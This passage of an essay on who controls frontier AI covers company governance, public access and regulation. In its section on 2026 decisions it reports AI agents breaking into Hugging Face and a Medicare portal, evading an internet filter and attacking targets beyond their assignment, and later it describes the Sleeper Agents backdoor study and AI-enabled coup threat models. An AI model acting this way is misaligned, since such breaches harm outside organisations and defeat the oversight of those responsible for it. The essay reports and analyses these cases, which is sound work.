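Ovadya and colleagues defend the early exercises, despite their flaws, by arguing that companies and the public both have to learn how to do this. They add that companies understand their own systems and can act faster than a legislature, and that some governments are less democratic than the processes a company might run. OpenAI's record gives this defence some support. The company learned about recruiting people and finding agreement from its grants, and two years after announcing them it was changing its rules in response to a survey. Two of the grant teams also found that people who had joined a discussion were more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

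The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, calls OpenAI's grants purely advisory and compares them to "market research masquerading as a public good", because OpenAI went on making decisions about releasing models as before. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's exercise, where the participants' constitution affected only part of the training and they had to take the rest of the development process as given. It also thinks suggestions such as "AI should be more convenient" show how little the organisers had told participants about the task.

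The comparison with market research is slightly unfair, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published their data so that outsiders could check how they had used it. Firms seldom do that with consumer surveys. But the charge that consultations give a company more legitimacy than it deserves is harder to dismiss. OpenAI said that greater legitimacy was a key goal of its survey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes further and presents such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of the technology. That is a strong claim to make for exercises in which a thousand people rank answers and the company decides what to do about the results.

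So far, the later exercises rank no higher on the scale than the early ones, though they should if the early ones were practice for something more binding. OpenAI's 2025 survey was at level 1, like Anthropic's exercise two years before. Two years is not very long, and OpenAI did reach people in far more countries. But a company could move up to level 2 without giving up its veto. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Anthropic's exercise could have counted as level 2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would reject them.

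## Who decides how frontier AI is built and who may use it

A company that asks the public for its views still decides what to do with them, and very few people make that decision. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week by early December and more than 100 million paid for it. The weekly total had passed one billion only in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The non-profit that controls OpenAI has 11 directors, about one for every 110 million weekly users.

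A lawmaking body can be democratic even if it is small. The lower house of India's parliament has 543 elected members and helps make laws for more than 1.4 billion people, but voters can vote those members out at the next election. Whether ChatGPT's users have comparable control depends on who can appoint, overrule or remove the people who run AI companies.

### Why so few companies build frontier models

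OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of the frontier models. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, compete with them. Several Chinese companies are some months behind and often release their models with open weights.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend a combined $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, later raised their planned spending further. Not all of this money pays for frontier AI, since the data centres also run the companies' other services and those of their cloud customers.

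OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. These are promises of future payment, so they aren't comparable to one year's spending. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic already pays SpaceX, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres.

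Costs like these keep the group small because a developer has to pay to build a model before anybody uses it, and building it costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion. Suppose that researching and training a model costs $3 billion (an invented but plausible figure). A company with 100 million subscribers paying $20 a month can cover that in six weeks, at $30 each. A newcomer with a million subscribers needs $3,000 from each, which would take twelve and a half years, and the model will be out of date within a year. The newcomer's real disadvantage is somewhat smaller, because running a model costs more as more people use it. But the newcomer must still persuade investors to risk the $3 billion first. ChatGPT's popularity is therefore part of why it has so few rivals.

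A developer can also cover its costs with fewer but richer customers. Mediasat reports that Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, though Anthropic disclosed only about 40 million customers. This is most likely because businesses make up a larger share of Anthropic's sales. If so, the customers with the most money again have most of the influence over what developers build.

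### Who can remove the people in charge

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the Foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general. Bracy adds in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that a special class of shares would preserve this power even if the Foundation sold its entire stake. Bracy is not neutral, since she campaigned over the restructuring, but her account on this point makes the Foundation look stronger.

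The weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, which OpenAI's critics published a year after the memorandum, counts only two who do not. If the company's board approved a reckless plan and these two outsiders wanted the Foundation to remove that board, nine of the eleven voters would be deciding on their own removal. The outsiders have relevant expertise. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

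The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own colleagues and successors. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, joined OpenAI's boards in July. Users had no vote on either appointment.

Even directors with full legal authority may be unable to use it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back in four days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, Altman or someone he designates also decides whether each model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards.

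Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". It therefore set up a trust with places for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust could at first elect one of five directors and was to gain the right to elect a majority over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

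On paper, the trust can now elect and remove the directors who make up most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing also gives the seven co-founders a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. But *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, describes a complication over the seventh seat.

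| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | The stockholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates a director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal |

Anthropic's founders are likely to control its nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors to choose board nominees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

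Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, is building the next model too fast. They can't dismiss him or order him to slow down, but they can replace their three directors with people who share their view. That would leave them one director short of a majority. If the seventh director sides with the chief executive, the trustees can remove that director only with the committee's consent, which the founders can refuse. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". It is also unclear whether the board has to approve a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring it.

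The trustees elect their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account written shortly before the share sale, notes that the agreement governing the trust was not public. Anthropic's founders helped choose the initial trustees, and Frazier calls the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The gamble may well succeed. A trustee with no shares to sell could protect the public better than an elected official who needs donations, but the public couldn't dismiss her.

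Alphabet and Meta use an older method, in which some shares carry ten votes each and the founders hold most of those shares. If a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and its founder holds 12 shares with ten votes each, the founder owns about 11% of the shares and casts 55% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every Meta share one vote, but Zuckerberg can defeat these proposals with his votes alone. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's founders in this tradition. Zuckerberg's majority comes from shares he owns, however, while Anthropic's special share has no monetary value and keeps its 50.1% however few ordinary shares the founders own.

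### Five decisions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, such as a web browser. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes the September pause to an agent that bypassed a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

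OpenAI decided on both pauses itself. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but they published their findings on 26 August, more than a week after the first pause began. OpenAI's board could have overruled the pauses, and the Foundation could have replaced the board. Hugging Face had no such power. OpenAI also kept the decision about when to restart, and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The pauses show that a developer can stop expensive work when it wants to, but people outside the company depended on its willingness to do so.

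According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), at the end of September OpenAI dropped its plan to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, because in internal tests it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designate, advised by the internal safety group. Kolter's committee could have blocked a release. No customer or outside body had to agree to the cancellation, and none could have insisted on a release. The committee's veto can't force the company to release a model either.

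OpenAI gave different groups of people different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get those capabilities in full. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. A maintainer of widely used free software in Nairobi might have excellent reasons to want the full version, but OpenAI decides whether she becomes a tester.

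The British government's AI Security Institute examined Astra before its release. The institute switched off the safeguards and found that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted. That is a good reason to restrict the model, and a legislature might have imposed the same restriction. But the institute had no power to forbid the release or choose the testers. Again, only OpenAI's own directors and safety committee could have blocked the company's plan.

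Anthropic's earlier decision loosened a restriction on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models need, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February removed that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the previous version, the board had to approve any change and consult the trust, but the trustees had no veto. They could have objected afterwards by replacing the directors they appoint, while the people the pledge was meant to protect had no effective way to object.

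Anthropic had a serious reason. If a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the pause will have made nobody safer. But every developer can say the same about its rivals, so the argument would justify dropping any pledge that a company makes alone. The case also illustrates Pettit's condition about goodwill better than most invented examples, because Anthropic had made the promise itself and could cancel it when keeping it began to look disadvantageous.

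### Access that owners can grade or withdraw

Owners of hosted models constantly decide who gets what, and Astra's testers are an extreme case. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are agents that watch a person's email and calendar and act without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI introduced them in September 2026 for customers on its expensive Pro plan and some business plans. In December it extended them to the $20 plan and to Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, who had been left out at launch. A related service that lets an agent pay for purchases was open only to American subscribers. OpenAI did not say whether people who pay nothing, about 1.1 billion by its own figures, would ever get dots. They all have access to ChatGPT, so the total number of users doesn't show how much access varies.

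Owners can also take access away, sometimes from people who have done nothing wrong. Many programmers used OpenAI's models through Cursor, a tool for writing code. In August 2026 SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, announced that the company would end Cursor's access and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI's stated reason was that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It called the decision "incredibly tough" and gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

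When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date, Clubic reports. For almost three weeks, people who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor knew that their access could end but not when. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters report in The Standard, Cursor, by now renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get more of them, including Astra. The agreement contains stronger protections against misuse, but the companies have not disclosed what those protections are or how much money is involved.

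Nobody has confirmed why OpenAI changed its mind. TechCrunch suggested that the company did not want to lose the revenue from a popular tool before selling its own shares to the public, and that SpaceX would welcome OpenAI as a big customer of its data centres. If revenue was the reason, the programmers' spending did protect them, and a defender of consumer sovereignty could count the episode as a modest success. But the programmers took no part in the negotiations, and their access depended on two companies in dispute with each other, both doorkeepers in Pettit's sense.

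Some models are not released to the public for months, or ever. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). OpenAI chose the problems, and mathematicians could read and check the results but could not give the model problems of their own.

A model can affect outside organisations even when only its developer can use it. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them used only internally, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was still in training.

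Internal models also help build their successors. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the company has told investors that it plans to go much further and have AI systems improve AI systems, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A model used this way is more like the machinery in Ford's factory than like a Model T. Even if the public eventually got access to everything the machinery produced, the developer would have had the best machinery first and used it to decide what came next.

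### Who should set the pace

Some of the people who run frontier AI companies think the technology is moving too fast for any one company to control. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across the world. Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in. Altman promised to do the same and agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Zuckerberg disagreed and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

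In the essay, an insider in effect admits that nobody deliberately chose the present pace. Each company might prefer that everyone went more slowly, but any company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was careful on this point in its filing, saying that it will accept evaluators whatever its rivals do but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. That position is at least consistent with its decision in February.

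Amodei's proposals would shift power in different ways. An evaluator working inside a company can find problems that outsiders would miss, but may not be able to stop a release. Coordination between companies would deal with the race, but the pace would be set by a handful of chief executives who had agreed not to undercut one another. That might be safer for the public than a race, but it would not be more democratic, and customers who wanted faster progress could fairly call it a cartel. Only the third proposal involves governments, some of which answer to voters. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that fell far short of the third proposal. They voluntarily promised internal controls and outside auditors.

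In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies have taken up the same question and say that somebody should set the pace. Their views deserve attention because they see the work directly and their employers can't easily replace them. But they are a few thousand highly paid specialists, many of whom own shares in those companies. Although they are well placed to know whether anybody is setting the pace now, they have no better claim than a nurse or a bus driver to decide what it should be.

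### Competition, investors and staff

The companies can reply that they are still constrained, because customers leave if a product disappoints them, investors can withhold money, and staff can resign.

Competition does constrain AI companies. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which counted as a disappointment in this industry. Mowshowitz attributes the disappointing growth partly to users' dislike of several new Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. A company in that position can't ignore what its customers want. But competition is also why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause and why it will not slow down alone. Competition punishes a company for being more cautious than its customers require, as well as for making a poor product. Anyone who wants the industry to agree on a slower pace is asking for less competition, and so can't rely on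 competition to keep the companies in check.

Investors have less say than the amount they invest would suggest. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record. Anyone with $83 could now own a voting share in a frontier developer. But according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and the founders' special share carries the rest. The founders can therefore outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined on those matters.

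Even the biggest investors hold shares without votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) values Amazon's stake at about $159 billion and Alphabet's at $149 billion. Both companies have influence of another kind, because they sell Anthropic computing power and because Anthropic may need more money to meet its commitments. Anthropic presents its independence from shareholders as a safeguard for its mission, and it may be right, since shareholders generally want profits. But the better this safeguard works, the less Anthropic can cite investors as a check on its founders.

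One clear benefit of a public listing is that Anthropic must now publish regular accounts and answer questions about them. Gadinis expects this pressure for openness to matter as much as the trust does. OpenAI has no such duty yet and does not plan to list until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to disclose so little. More disclosure would help outsiders find out about bad decisions, though usually after the company had made them.

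Of the three, staff have the most impressive record. OpenAI's employees took four days to reverse the dismissal of a chief executive whom the board had said it could not trust. Nobody outside the company, including its customers, has managed as much. The employees may have been right, but they had money at stake, because a sale of their shares was pending when the board acted. Anthropic has now given its employees a special class of share that lets them vote on certain limited matters. This gives staff a check on the company, but by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the employees' vote also helps the founders overrule the one body they set up to consider everyone else's interests.

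## Whether wide access limits the power of those who build AI

People can limit what a powerful organisation does without having any say in its decisions. A tenant with a good lawyer has no vote in her landlord's company, but the landlord is less likely to keep her deposit. Defenders of wide access to AI expect a similar effect. They argue that if everyone has a capable model, people can start rival businesses, organise, expose wrongdoing and defend themselves, so it matters less who controls the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic.

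In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit considered giving weaker people enough resources to defend themselves against stronger ones, which he called the strategy of reciprocal power. He put more trust in laws and constitutions, partly because the weak can seldom become strong enough. But access to AI that made people harder to dominate would be worth having even if it gave them no control over how AI is made.

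### The case for putting AI in everyone's hands

Sam Altman has argued for wide access many times. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he warned of authoritarian governments using AI to control people "through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he proposed that developers first make sure AI systems do what people really want, then make superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He expects people to make plenty of mistakes with it, but thinks society learns and adapts quickly when many people are free to experiment.

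Mark Zuckerberg made a similar promise in July 2025, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that everyone should have a superintelligence to help them pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work and have humanity live "on a dole of its output". But the assistant he describes "knows us deeply" and works through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. If Meta runs this assistant, the company will know a great deal about the people the assistant is supposed to empower. Zuckerberg also said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Nolan (2025), writing in *Fortune*, took this as a sign that the company might retreat from open models. The following April, Meta released Muse Spark without the weights.

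Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defends decentralised and democratic "differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He wants engineers to speed up technologies that protect people, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, and to design them so that users needn't trust a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other because small communities can run their own affairs when defence is easy, as the Swiss have done. If attack is easy instead, people tend to fight until the strongest of them rules the rest.

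Altman, Zuckerberg and Buterin could add that access doesn't depend on having a good government. The United States has about 340 million people, so most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users can't vote for the Congress that could regulate OpenAI. Someone who lives under a dictator can't vote for anyone with power, and she would probably be worse off if her government took control of AI. A capable model on her own computer might be her only protection.

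Altman (2026) says in *Our principles* that everyone should have access to AI, but that "key decisions about AI" must also come from democratic processes and not only from AI labs. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* objects that Altman's essay never mentions a world of many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain everyone's supplier and still call itself a force for decentralisation. Altman has since partly answered this objection, saying that it would not be good for only OpenAI to have the technology and that several competing companies would be better (NDTV, *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*).

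### Ellsberg's photocopier

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) suggests that the photocopier may be inherently more democratic than broadcast television. Soviet dissidents and the American whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg used photocopiers to spread forbidden information.

Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon. In 1969 he spent many nights copying a secret history of the Vietnam War, about 7,000 pages long, on a Xerox machine at a friend's advertising agency. *The New York Times* began to publish it in June 1971. The Nixon administration got a court order to stop publication, but the Supreme Court ruled against the government later that month.

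Ellsberg needed legible copies, not a better machine than the Pentagon's, so Winner's comparison of a personal computer to a hang glider doesn't apply to him. Many other useful tasks don't require better technology than an opponent has. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation needs an appeal that cites the right clause of her policy. A model that can find the clause helps her no matter how many models the insurer owns.

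Ellsberg also needed a machine that nobody was guarding, a newspaper willing to publish and judges willing to allow it. Soviet institutions kept their photocopiers locked up, so dissidents produced most of their banned literature with typewriters and carbon paper. Stanley adds that manufacturers can build in features that trace a printout to the copier that made it and even to the person who used it.

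Millions of people can use a technology to hold other institutions to account without changing how its maker behaves. Daniel Ellsberg's photocopies of the Pentagon Papers embarrassed the US government but had no effect on Xerox, which made the copier he used. About ten years later, Xerox could still keep the source code of its printer from Richard Stallman.

An AI developer is also better placed to protect itself than Xerox was, because Xerox didn't know what Ellsberg was copying. An employee who uses a hosted model to sort through evidence against its developer sends that evidence to the developer's computers. The developer may have promised not to look, but she has to trust that promise. She would be safer running an open-weight model on her own machine, which might be several months behind the best models but would be good enough to sort documents.

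Access is even less help to someone who wants to build models that compete with a developer's. Customers may use ChatGPT to start a travel agency, but OpenAI's terms of use forbid them from using its output to develop competing models.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the most extreme abuse of concentrated control over AI, which is using it to seize a country. Taking power this way used to require many people's help, and plots often failed because soldiers refused to fire or civil servants refused to carry out orders. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, one person or a small group might be able to seize power without anyone else's cooperation.

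Those who build AI might seize power through exclusive access to it. The head of an AI company might have an unreleased model that is far better than any other at breaking into computer systems. He could set thousands of copies to finding weaknesses in military networks, planning the takeover and writing propaganda. Without AI he would have needed thousands of experts, and some of them would have gone to the police. Wider access would reduce this danger, because the armed forces, rival companies and independent researchers could use the same model to find and repair the weaknesses. But they would need it before he acted, and developers keep some of their best models in-house for months. The previous model would be much less useful to them.

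Davidson and colleagues also worry about hidden loyalties. Someone inside a developer could train a model to behave impartially until a particular moment and then serve that person. Widespread use makes this worse, because if the army, the tax office and the main broadcaster all run on the same model, whoever planted the loyalty can exploit it in all three.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of this kind of training. Their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A billion people could have used such a model throughout 2023 without noticing the hidden behaviour. Anthropic's researchers later used the internal activity of models like these to detect when they were about to misbehave. Outsiders need the weights to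 try this. But Anthropic had planted the behaviour itself, and a loyalty that somebody had worked hard to conceal might be much harder to find.

Whether access reduces either danger depends on what kind of access people have.

| What people have | Effect on exclusive access | Effect on hidden loyalties |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to one developer's model | Reduces it if the public gets the model as early as insiders do, but the developer can cut people off | None, or makes the damage worse, because more institutions depend on the same model |
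| Downloadable weights | Reduces it if the model is as good as the one insiders use | Lets outsiders look for the loyalty, though they may miss it |
| Models from several independent developers | Reduces it if the models are about equally capable | Limits the damage, because one model can check another's work |

The paper also discusses the danger that a head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to him. Citizens' access to chatbots would do very little to prevent this, because it would not change who commands the army.

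### The same model with different budgets

Even when everyone can use the same model on the same day, some people can do far more with it. Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget for each problem, the model solved two. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a computing cost of more than $220,000, which would pay for over 900 years of ChatGPT at $20 a month. The numbers are small and luck may explain some of the difference, but the extra attempts probably helped.

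The gap is larger when a developer uses its own model on a large scale. In one day, a developer running about 30,000 agents at once gets as much agent time as a subscriber running one agent gets in 82 years. The developer also pays only its own computing costs, while the subscriber has to stay within the limits of her plan.

Altman's rule of thumb makes this sound less alarming. PC Gamer's *In a mere decade* reports his observation that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from one agent's computing to 30,000 times as much is about four and a half tenfold increases, so nobody should expect answers that are 30,000 times better. The developer's extra computing hardly matters to a subscriber who wants a sound appeal letter.

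But the rule is about how intelligent a model is, and a developer can also give each of 30,000 agents a different job. Those agents could check 30,000 programs for weaknesses in about the time the subscriber's agent takes to check one. In *Three Observations*, Altman suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. This would help people with the tasks they already have, but it would narrow the gap only if their budgets grew faster than the developers'. Altman also conceded in the essay that technology does not seem bound to make people more equal.

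A developer can direct all its agents at one goal immediately, while ChatGPT's users are busy with separate tasks and would have to find one another and agree on an aim before their numbers counted for much. A defender of access could point out that the users' combined use is very large. If 1.2 billion people each used ChatGPT for ten minutes a week, they would get 200 million hours of help, about 40 times as much as 30,000 agents working continuously. The ten minutes is a guess, however, and an agent does more in an hour than a chatbot that spends most of the time waiting for its user to type. If the users did agree to restrain the developer, it could also switch the service off.

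The developer's lead matters most when the developer uses its agents to build the next model. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. The essay sets three goals for OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy and to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The automated researcher would belong to OpenAI, so people could get a better assistant every year and still fall further behind the company that supplies it.

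Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that in October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the race for advanced AI could end. In one, a developer is the first to build a system that can improve itself, and the developer's economic lead grows until it can cut its rivals off from the chips they need. Altman likened this to melting their processors. He called the outcome terrible and said he had included it only for completeness. It could happen while the winner still sold subscriptions, and a billion people might still be using its chatbot.

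### What else wide access spreads

People can also use a capable model to hurt one another. If only one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users wanted to do serious harm, that would be 1,200 people. Most would fail, or would do only what they could have done without AI. But a model that could help even one of them kill thousands would be dangerous even if almost everyone else used it honestly.

Altman accepts some of this risk. According to Khaama Press' *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says AI Benefits Justify Accepting Some Risks*, he told Politico that AI could contribute to hacking and fraud, but that trying to prevent every bad consequence would also limit the benefits. Accepting the risk is reasonable for fraud, which societies have always had to live with, but much less so for the new pathogens he mentions in *Our principles*. He thinks society will have to prepare defences against those. He also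 says there that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience. That could be wise, but it means OpenAI can decide how much power people have to check it.

Buterin thinks that spreading powerful tools without strengthening defences is self-defeating. When attack is easy, people live in constant danger of catastrophe, and somebody can offer to protect them and then stay in charge permanently. If an attack killed many people, voters might well agree to let one company or government agency hold all the strongest models, and wide access would have helped cause the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

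He illustrates the alternative with a story set in 2042. A dangerous virus appears in a city, and residents download a software update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. When a test is positive, enough of them wear masks and stay at home that the outbreak dies away in two months. The residents protect themselves without having to obey anyone, and none of their equipment would be much use for an attack. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence that defence will keep up with attack. Many AI capabilities also can't be divided neatly into defensive and offensive ones, because finding a weakness in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

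The capabilities that are most dangerous to give to everyone, such as breaking into well-defended computers, are also among the most useful to a small group that wants to seize power. This makes it hard to rely on wide access to prevent coups. OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber capabilities to a few testers, which protects the public from criminals but brings back exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing such capabilities among several independent groups. The armed forces, a rival developer and a public institute could watch one another without a billion people having the same tools. This seems much safer than either extreme, though it relies on a few well-placed organisations and gives ordinary users no role.

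### When access works as a check

Access to AI can help the public change a real production decision, such as where a data centre is built. For example, residents might object to a new data centre but have no time to read the developer's 2,000-page planning application. A retired teacher gives it to a chatbot, perhaps the developer's own product, which finds that the estimate of water use on one page is half the figure on another. She checks both pages and raises the discrepancy at the public hearing, and the council refuses permission until the developer explains it. She needs only a basic model, and the developer can't make the error disappear even with 30,000 AI agents.

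She succeeds because the law requires the developer to publish its plans and the council can reject them. If she thinks the same developer is training its next model too fast, she has no application to give her chatbot and no hearing to attend. She could ask the chatbot to write an excellent letter to the company, but the company could ignore it.

Better tools for the public don't reduce a developer's lead in building models, because the developer also has better tools and far more computing power to run them on. Competitors can reduce the lead if they have their own chips and money. Otherwise, someone must be able to restrain the developer directly. Buterin, despite his dislike of central control, would first try making people legally liable for the damage their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would fit industrial AI hardware with a component that shuts it down unless three major international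 bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all sign their approval each week. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

Buterin's scheme would exempt consumer hardware. If the three bodies withheld their signatures, a household could keep using the small model on its laptop while the developers' data centres stood idle, so the pause would narrow the gap between households and developers as well as slow the race. People who had only hosted access would lose most of it. The scheme would also need governments to agree on the three bodies and make chipmakers fit the component, and wide access to AI cannot force governments to do either.

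## Law, public ownership and co-operatives as means of public control

A government can restrain an AI developer by passing a law, without waiting for chipmakers to fit shut-off components. How much the law achieves depends largely on whether it makes the developer disclose a decision or lets somebody else change it. Most laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure, like a rule that restaurants must display their hygiene ratings. A restaurant with a poor rating may lose customers, but it can go on cooking in a dirty kitchen unless an inspector has the power to close it.

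### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows the EU's executive, the European Commission, to request that a developer restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it (*Article 93*). Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks", roughly dangers on a scale that could affect the whole Union. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

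The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine for ignoring such a request of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue of $17 billion would come to $68 billion over a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The company could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

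Suppose the European Commission suspects that a new model makes it easy to attack hospitals' computers. As the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks. If those aren't enough, it can demand documents and then access to the model for its own tests. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. The developer may offer other measures instead, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The model can be withdrawn, but the procedure gives the developer several chances to avoid this.

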